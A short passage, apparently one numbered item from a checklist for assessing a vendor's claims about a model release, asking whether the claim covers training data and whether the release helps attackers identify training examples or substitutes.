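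7. **Does the claim cover training data as well as weights?** If so, the vendor should test whether the release helps an attacker recognise training examples or find substitutes for them. A low score for model theft does not answer this.
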